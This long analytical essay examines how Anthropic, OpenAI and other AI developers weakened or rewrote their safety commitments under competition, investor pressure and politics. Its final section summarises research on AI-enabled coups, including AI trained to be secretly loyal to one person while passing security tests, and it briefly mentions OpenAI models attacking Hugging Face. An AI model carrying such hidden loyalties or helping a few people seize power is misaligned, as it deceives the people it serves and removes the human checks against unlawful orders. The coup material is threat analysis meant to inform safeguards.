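Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. If a model passed a certain capability level, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Because the commitment covered training, Anthropic would have had to stop development as well as release if a safeguard was missing.

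In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credits the rule with pushing the company to build better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, which it needed for the level called ASL-3. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and found this feasible even without other companies doing the same. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

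Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in October 2024. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the announcement, in which the company said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But it changed many of the rules around that commitment, both in that rewrite and in two smaller revisions in 2025.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
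| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full tests at least every six months of model improvements, instead of every three | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model's ability to copy itself and adapt leads to more testing, instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards | The abilities first considered did not need the stronger safeguards |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | No promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
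| 2.2 (May 2025) | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats do not depend on theft |

Each reason is plausible, and some of these changes probably improved the policy. A careful test every six months may well reveal more than a rushed one every three. But Anthropic lengthened the interval just after it finished a round of tests three days late, one of several small lapses that Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its log of policy versions. It also excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard in the same month it first applied the standard to a model.

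### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the unconditional promise with two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do. The second sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" this list alone.

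The difference is clearest for AI that could take over the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such a system make a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state could not use it, or a stolen copy of it, to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. That would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic's own plan promises only work towards meeting this recommendation: funding ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development, examining its models for signs of bad behaviour and getting better at attacking its own safeguards.

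Anthropic's plan is firmer for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. The company commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections for these models at least as strong as they are now. Version 3.0 therefore kept the main safeguards already in use but withdrew a promise about later ones, most of which Anthropic had never defined.

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leads to a bad result for all. It argued that if a careful developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In version 3.4, Anthropic repeats the argument word for word and admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of the problem.

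In exchange, it committed to publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, explaining why their benefits justify their risks. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and one other officer decide. These requirements make a risky decision more visible and perhaps more embarrassing, but they do not forbid it.

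Anthropic must also keep a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals are not binding, although the company says it will try not to weaken them just because it has missed them. One goal was to build an internal system for attacking its own classifiers that would find as many weaknesses as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Voluntary targets can evidently lead to safety work, but Anthropic chose this one itself, expected with moderate confidence to reach it, and graded its own result.

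Four smaller revisions followed, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. In April the Trust gained the power to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May Anthropic redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. It had covered a model that could "significantly help" an expert team, but now covers one that can stand in for scarce specialists, which is harder to reach. However, the weapon now need only be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19, far less than the old text required. In July the company stopped promising to show the full Risk Report to all staff with ordinary clearance and promised it to at least 200 employees instead. The July version, 3.4, was still current on 2 December 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) policy page.

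### Promises that depend on the competition

Appendix A contains what remains of Anthropic's promise to delay, as commitments that depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its previous rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, with further acceleration likely.

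| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has or will very soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
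| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build highly capable models. One rival is careful, and the other has almost no safeguards. Anthropic's promise to delay if it leads the race does not apply, because it is not in the lead. Its promise to delay if every competitor has strong safety measures does not apply either, because one rival lacks them. Anthropic might have to adopt a good safeguard from the careful rival, but it could continue development while doing so. The appendix therefore requires no delay in a close race with a careless rival, the situation in which the models in *Racing to the Precipice* predict the deepest cuts to safety.

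Anthropic would answer that a delay in that case would do no good, since the careless rival would carry on. In April 2026, after readers asked whether the policy still allowed such a pause, it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. But this is weaker than a promise to pause, and rivals cannot rely on it when they decide how careful to be.

The appendix has something in common with the models of Fudenberg and Koh, in which firms hold back as long as they can see each other doing so. Anthropic hopes that developers who show their safety work clearly can avoid a race to the bottom. The appendix also shares the models' weakness, which is that firms may not be able to see what their rivals are doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies, and both of its promises to delay take effect only if there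 is clear or strong evidence about rivals' unreleased models.

These provisions may soon matter. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The promises that apply to those models depend partly on what Anthropic's competitors have built.

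### OpenAI's permission to adjust

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The April 2025 clause on less careful rivals lets OpenAI adjust these requirements. If it does, it commits to acknowledging the change publicly, checking the effect on overall risk, and keeping its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably meaning more protective than its rival's.

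On paper, OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI can relax its requirements only if it shows that a rival has released something dangerous, while Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it can show that its rivals are far behind or careful. If neither company knows much about its competitors, OpenAI's requirements stay in force and Anthropic has no duty to delay. OpenAI's trigger is also easier to observe, since releases are public.

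The condition about overall risk is the hardest to judge. In a hypothetical example, five developers all have good safeguards, and the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1%. One of them drops its safeguards, and the risk rises to 3%. Anyone who wants to misuse AI can now use that developer's models, so each developer that follows adds only 0.3 percentage points and can fairly argue that its contribution is small. But if all four follow, the risk reaches 4.2%, 40% higher than after the first developer's decision. The duty to stay more protective than the rival limits this increase only a little, because that minimum falls whenever the rival's safeguards do.

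*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the April 2025 text, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The gap became urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's model Astra approached that level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August. Anthropic had also left the highest levels of its policy largely blank, and it rewrote the policy as its models approached them.

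It is still unclear whether OpenAI will keep the clause on rivals. When it declared Astra Critical on 1 September, two weeks after announcing the rewrite, it applied the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement that contains the clause. In November, OpenAI described new layers of protection in an account of its safeguards, but it does not appear to have published a replacement framework by early December. In the meantime, the company was acting more cautiously, and it paused some of its training twice.

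Both companies also have separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI presented its own, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, with practices that go beyond the law. Separate documents are practical because regulators ask for particular things, but they also mean that a company can rewrite a voluntary promise without changing what it has told regulators it will do.

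### The rest of the industry

Google DeepMind and Meta also made parts of their policies depend on other developers. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some safeguards do much less good if only one developer has them. Meta's 2025 framework required it to stop developing a model at the top risk level, but a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already enabled the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable it.

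In its *AI Safety Index* of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that four of nine companies had weakened or voided commitments to pause. Seven reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, and the best grade was a C+. The institute campaigns on AI risk and organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, so its choice of indicators probably reflects its view that such commitments matter. The finding about the four companies depends less on that view than the grades do, because anyone can compare the old and new wording of a policy.

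*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025) assessed only the text of twelve frameworks, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that combined the best practices found among them would have scored 52%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a clear point at which the company must pause development.

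Stelling and colleagues finished before Anthropic published version 3.0, so the low scores describe the frameworks before that change. Many of the promises that companies weakened in 2026 may already have been vague. If so, the companies gave up little by weakening them, and outsiders lost less protection than headlines about broken pledges suggest. Both assessments mostly examine policies and practices, so neither can show how much any change has raised the risk of disaster.

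### Competition, experience or politics?

The companies' own wording most readily supports competition as the explanation, because the new clauses explicitly mention rivals. Frontier Voices quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME magazine that unilateral commitments did not seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The timing also suggests that competition played a role. Anthropic had its first models of the powerful Mythos class in February 2026, the same month it dropped the promise. The policy was becoming more expensive to keep because it might soon have held those models back.

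Still, Anthropic kept the Mythos models from general release until June, even though it had already given up the promise. This suggests that faster releases were not its only reason for changing the policy.

Anthropic attributes the change more to experience. It had expected its capability thresholds to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they did not. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous and arrived after more powerful models had appeared. Two weeks before it published version 3.0, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required increasingly subjective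 judgements.

Anthropic also expected to need some safeguards that no single company could put in place alone. RAND considers its highest security level, meant to stop the most determined operations by the most capable states, "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own top levels loosely enough to comply easily, but says it rejected this option because it would have defeated the purpose.

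In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, defends the change. He accepts that the old policy gave people the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". But he points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge of deception, but it also suggests that competition influenced the policy from the start.

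The word "unworkable" covers two different problems. Anthropic may have been unable to build the highest level of security by itself, but it could have stopped training until it had that security. It thought stopping was a bad idea because others would continue. Experience therefore explains why Anthropic replaced its fixed tests and lists of safeguards, while competition explains why it no longer promised to wait for them. Anthropic would say it was concerned about how a lone pause would affect the world's safety as well as its own business. These two motives are hard to separate when a company believes the world is safer with it at the frontier.

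Anthropic's third reason is politics. It had hoped that governments would see the danger as models improved and help impose safeguards on everyone. Instead, it says, policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety made little headway at the federal level in the United States. This probably did make a unilateral promise less attractive, since Anthropic could no longer expect the law to hold its rivals to similar safeguards. But politics cannot explain all of the changes, because Anthropic made the first set in October 2024, before the change of administration in Washington. And if only four of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* weakened their commitments to pause, a political climate that most of them shared is not enough to explain which ones did. Some of the other five, however, may never have made such a commitment.

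Better evidence could help separate the three explanations. Internal documents from before February 2026 would show whether Anthropic's staff had judged particular safeguards impossible, or feasible but too slow. If politics was the main cause, companies should restore firmer promises once governments impose rules on everyone. If competition was the main cause, a long lead or a verified agreement among developers should have the same effect, even without new laws. If experience was the main cause, the promises would stay conditional under either condition, but the tests and safeguards would become more precise as the science improved. The White House and leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments in September 2026, and more than two months later Appendix A was unchanged since July. This is an imperfect test of the political explanation, because voluntary commitments are much weaker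 than law and two months is a short time.

### Broken promises and costly choices

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it would have had to keep it, and said openly that it was acting before its models reached the highest levels, so version 3.0 was not strictly the broken promise that critics tend to describe. But a promise to pause is meant to hold when pausing becomes inconvenient, and rivals and the public gain little from one that the company can cancel as that moment approaches. Chris Painter of METR warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

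GovAI, an AI policy research centre, welcomes the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, and thinks honesty about a company's limits is better than a commitment the company would not follow in practice. But it worries that other companies will cite Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Some companies copied Anthropic's policy, as Anthropic had hoped in 2023, and they may copy its retreat just as readily.

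In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed at odds with its concern about safety (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). They include deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Two of the nine, version 3.0 and Anthropic's separate compliance framework for legal duties, concern the company's commitments. Calvin says the framework contains nothing binding about how the company uses models internally.

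Dario Amodei replied on 21 October in a long post on the social network X. He called the spending on computing and research ordinary business, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill and some of its public statements better. He defended version 3.0 and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He then gave nine examples of his own, all from the past year, of choices that he said had made AI safer and cost Anthropic commercially:

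- supporting SB 53, California's AI transparency law, and other state laws
- using very strict biological safeguards
- delaying the general release of Mythos
- publishing an essay in favour of AI regulation
- accepting a clash with the US Department of War
- supporting controls on chip exports
- refusing to sell to companies based in China
- publishing long reports on its models
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

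The delay of Mythos is probably the best example, because it clearly set Anthropic back and was clearly tied to a safeguard. Anthropic had the models in February but gave them only to a few partners in cyber defence until June, when stronger protections were ready. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's own estimate that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei also said that rivals use Anthropic's strict biological filters as a selling point against it, and that the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees that the nine choices required substantial sacrifices, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced several of them.

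The reply is good evidence that Anthropic talks about safety even when it has something to lose. It does less to answer the complaint that, under version 3.0, Anthropic decides case by case what it once promised in advance. Outsiders who trust Amodei's judgement may not mind, but those who doubt it, or who wonder who will run the company in five years, have lost an advance promise that a record of good decisions cannot replace.

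Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Anthropic can do more for safety by leading the field, because its example then has more influence. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take an interest in those practices. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, objects that this is not enough. He is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would do it less safely, but he is confident that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, a company that cites a collective action problem should be judged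 mainly by how hard it tries to solve it.

Amodei's essay proposes laws that would limit the pace of frontier development for everyone, and describes steps Anthropic has already taken alone, such as giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. On 30 November, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This may be a harder test than delaying Mythos, which Anthropic did when it had a lead of several months. By October, the company believed that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. But the pause is narrower than the 2023 promise because it applies only to general release, and Amodei still considers stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable".

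## How does the need for capital affect a company's safety commitments?

A company that delays a model still has to pay for the computers it ordered to train and run it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about six times the $131 billion the company had on hand before it listed on the stock market in November 2026.

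In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that AI companies' dependence on investors and computing suppliers leaves them little room for voluntary safety commitments. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, thinks they predicted what followed.

### The argument that only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier

Hermle and Leicht reason roughly as follows:

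1. A developer that wants to make AI safer has to work at the frontier, because it needs to understand the most advanced models and attract the best researchers.
2. Frontier training costs so much that only large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, very large investors can pay for it.
3. These backers want a return, and will take their money and computing power elsewhere if a company seems willing to hold back a profitable model for safety's sake.
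4. The companies that remain at the frontier therefore act as profit-maximisers, whatever their founders believe.
5. Nobody outside the company can enforce a voluntary commitment, so a profit-maximiser drops it when it becomes costly.

The argument holds even if no one has bad intentions. Hermle and Leicht also accept that safety work often improves a product, so they expect companies to keep doing the kind that pays for itself.

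The argument that the need for capital weakens safety commitments depends on the claim that backers will abandon a cautious company. High costs alone do not prove this, since a backer may believe that caution protects its investment, or may have no better developer to fund. If backers tolerate some expensive caution, a company can stay at the frontier without maximising profit. It might still drop its commitments, but because of competition rather than the need for capital.

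Hermle and Leicht's main example is OpenAI in November 2023. The board of its nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft, which had invested billions and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire him and his staff, and most employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The episode shows that a major supplier and the staff can together force a board with full legal authority to reverse its decision. It is weaker evidence that investors punish caution, because the board never gave a specific safety dispute as its reason.

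### What investors accepted in 2026

Stock-market listings offered a better test, because a company must tell investors about anything that might hurt them. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its filing on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI submitted its own a week later without deciding when to list, as Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. OpenAI's draft is still confidential, but Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026).

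On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against those of other people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern it says some of its staff share. Anthropic tells public investors that their shares will generally not let them affect the outcome of any vote.

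Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's duty to humanity might lead some investors to value the shares less. If some did, demand from other investors was enough to offset it. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the shares sold above the expected range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the listing raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it.

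The strict version of the argument therefore looks wrong. Investors will finance a company that gives them almost no control and tells them it may put other interests ahead of theirs. But they may have bet that Anthropic would rarely put those other interests first. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow development on its own. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic said its success depends largely on building the best frontier models and conceded that their capabilities might then advance faster than its safety measures. Investors could take this as a warning or as reassurance that the company would keep competing.

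Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote at length about risks to investors but little about risks to everyone else. The imbalance is unsurprising because securities law protects investors, but it matters because a share price doesn't reflect most of the harm to outsiders.

Anthropic announced a pause on general releases on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Shareholders could not have voted the pause down, but they can sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money again or to pay staff in stock. A few days are too short to test Hermle and Leicht's central claim, but it will be hard to defend if Anthropic keeps the pause while rivals release better models and its investors do not sell.

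### How the pressure reaches a release date

Contracts for computing power may put more pressure on a company than its shareholders do. Mills reports that some of Anthropic's agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. If the company fails to meet certain obligations, it could be in default on others, have to repay debt early and risk losing access to computing power.

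A delay does more damage to a company's profit when its payments are fixed. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11%, which is a profit of about $1.8 billion. If a delayed model reduced revenue by 11%, the whole profit would disappear if the company could not reduce its costs, but would fall by only 11% if costs fell in proportion to revenue. A company with large minimum payments is less able to reduce its costs, so it has more to gain from releasing on time.

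Anthropic could probably survive a delay of several months, because it had spent little of the $141 billion it had raised and its business brought in more cash than it used in the first half of the year. But it still needs either rapid growth or more outside money to meet its computing commitments.

Funding can also arrive in instalments. Augment, a platform for trading shares in private companies, reports in *Anthropic's S-1* that Amazon has committed up to $33 billion in total to Anthropic, some of it tied to milestones. Milestones based on sales would reward an early release, though ones based on reliability might reward more testing. Unusually for investors, Amazon and Google also sell computing power to Anthropic, so its faster growth can benefit them both as shareholders and as suppliers.

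Traders quickly come to expect growth. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than in the previous quarter, yet Mowshowitz calls this "not good growth" and says prediction markets' estimate of the company's value fell by about 4%. He attributes the slowdown partly to rivals' stronger models. A listed company reports such figures every quarter, which gives its managers a regular reason to want a new model released before the next results.

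Pressure can affect a company's safety tests before it affects the written policy. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who said the company's old safety framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding them could have forced a costly slowdown. Karnofsky does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

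Gallagher, whose article draws on monitoring by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, describes three releases in which other companies read their own rules narrowly:

- **OpenAI** released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. Critics said its framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company had not shown to be adequate. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it meant the rule only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.
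- **Google** released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 the same month without publishing new risk tests, although its score on one reasoning benchmark was more than double that of Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said the earlier tests applied, then that it had run additional ones and found the model safe.
- **xAI** set a rule in August 2025 against deploying a model that lied more than half of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

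None of these cases proves that investors influenced the decision. Google's case suggests that a company may make such a decision without investor pressure, since Google can fund much of its AI work from an established and very profitable business. Competition over release dates may be enough, however the company is funded. If so, outside capital strengthens an existing temptation, a more modest conclusion than Hermle and Leicht's.

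### OpenAI's preparedness team and its postponed listing

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin's account of the report, OpenAI divided this work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The same account describes the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing, which would make it a direct example of investor pressure.

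OpenAI rejected the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article.

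Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but they disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists. Constantin worried that no single team could now see the risks in every area, though Jain may be able to if all these leaders report to her. The arrangement could work well if she has the authority and staff to compare risks across subjects and delay a release. It would be weaker if the leaders spent most of their time on the product teams. The reported reorganisation is therefore poor evidence that preparing to list on the stock market reduced safety, although the suspicion was reasonable because the change came so soon after a serious failure.

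A month later, OpenAI postponed the listing. Altman said that "given everything happening with safety", going public then would be ill-advised, and that the company felt no pressure to do so, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. He ruled out an IPO in 2026. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, quote him as saying of the safety work ahead that he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company".

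The delay suggests that a frontier developer need not take capital whenever investors offer it. But Altman's remark implies that safety work is easier without public shareholders, which is close to what Hermle and Leicht would say. The company may also have delayed for commercial reasons, since public alarm about AI had risen that week and might have lowered the share price.

### Who can overrule whom

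Both companies have legal structures meant to protect their missions from investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This protects directors legally if they give up profit for safety, but doesn't specify how much they should give up. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance these interests, so the people most exposed to a disaster cannot enforce the requirement.

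Votes matter more in practice. The table combines Anthropic's filing with details from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Who | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on most shareholder matters, including directors the Trust does not choose | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days |
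| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No vote on most other shareholder matters |
| Public shareholders | The remaining 49.9% of votes | Cannot outvote united founders |
| Employees other than founders | Votes on a few special matters | No general vote |
| Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | No votes on their special shares, except where the law requires them | Shares generally gain votes if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

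Anthropic's founders needed special votes because they own little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that once the founders' special share lapses, only some directors will face election each year, which makes a quick takeover harder.

The Trust is a weaker check on Anthropic's own leaders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. The Trust's agreement is not public, and the Trust can lose influence by leaving a board seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a board that had seven seats in early October, four of them for the Trust to fill. The Trust had filled three, and shareholders had chosen the other three directors. If the board had split along those lines,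 Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote, because the chief executive could break a tie.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the Trust can also stop company decisions. The Trust has used its power to appoint directors, but there appears to be no public case of it blocking a release. That could mean management anticipates its objections, that the two agree, or that the Trust is reluctant to object.

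OpenAI's business also became a public benefit corporation when it completed its restructuring in October 2025. Its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove directors, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release. Formally, the foundation has more direct control than Anthropic's Trust. But the old nonprofit board could also dismiss the chief executive, and when it did, the decision was reversed after Microsoft and the staff opposed it. Voting rights can protect a company from pressure by shareholders, but they offer much less protection against a supplier that can withdraw computing power or employees who can leave.

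### When customers pay for safety

Investors may want more safety if customers do. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (CNAS, 2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, argues that much depends on whom a developer sells to. Businesses and governments tend to avoid risk, so they are likely to demand safe and secure products. Consumers often cannot judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on other people. When a developer uses its models internally, there is no customer to complain and governments can see little of what goes on. (Richard Fontaine, who runs CNAS, is also one of Anthropic's trustees.)

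OpenAI's recent growth fits the hopeful part of this account. According to Estrada, its revenue from businesses grew by 32% between June and July 2026, while its total annualised revenue grew by 20%. In September it launched a version of ChatGPT for banks and other financial firms. A bank that suffers a serious failure can cancel a large contract, so OpenAI now has more to lose from carelessness. The July figures are too early to show whether the Hugging Face attack put such customers off.

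Long-term owners have a similar reason to be careful. An investor who plans to sell within a year may gain from a rushed release even if it causes trouble later, but one who plans to hold for decades will still own the shares then. Investors with stakes across the economy would also lose if a cyberattack damaged their other companies. This is a reason to welcome patient investors, though they can also be the most eager to fund a race for a very large prize.

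Customer demand for safety is weakest for the uses of AI that may matter most before AGI. Anthropic told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as having AI improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A cautious bank may insist on a reliable chatbot, but it can't easily tell how carefully the developer supervises the models that build the next model.

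## Which individuals gain from weaker constraints?

The few people who give orders to a developer's internal models also decide how carefully to supervise those models. They could gain power as well as profit from a model that never refused. Most other individuals who want weaker constraints have more ordinary reasons, such as earning a bonus, meeting a deadline or getting an answer to a reasonable question.

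### Leaders and the power to give orders

A would-be dictator needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out decrees, and any of them can refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly held back, and lawmakers voted the decree down within hours.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discusses the paper in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). He is concerned with people who misuse obedient AI, rather than with AI that rebels. He and his colleagues think an AI-enabled coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that a very small group or a single person could carry it out.

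A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal only to him. Each replacement might look like an ordinary way to save money, but after enough of them, nobody would be left to refuse an unlawful order.

The head of an AI company could also have a model trained to be secretly loyal to him while it appears to serve its buyer. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a secret loyalty could pass from one generation to the next.

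Their remaining risk factor, exclusive access, requires no tampering. If one company or government department had AI far better than anyone else's at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, a few senior people could use it to gain power step by step before outsiders knew what the AI could do.

Leaders can want fewer constraints without plotting anything. Officials like their orders carried out quickly, and executives may want to test a model without refusals getting in the way. The incentive to have an obedient system is therefore structural, while using one to seize power depends much more on character. But once the system exists, a later leader can use it for purposes its first owner never considered. The threat of punishment would do little to deter that leader, since a successful usurper controls the courts.

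Davidson and colleagues propose that developers write and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several institutions. They say governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Even powerful people have a reason to agree to these measures now, because none of them can be sure who will control the strongest system later and each would gain from limits on whoever does.

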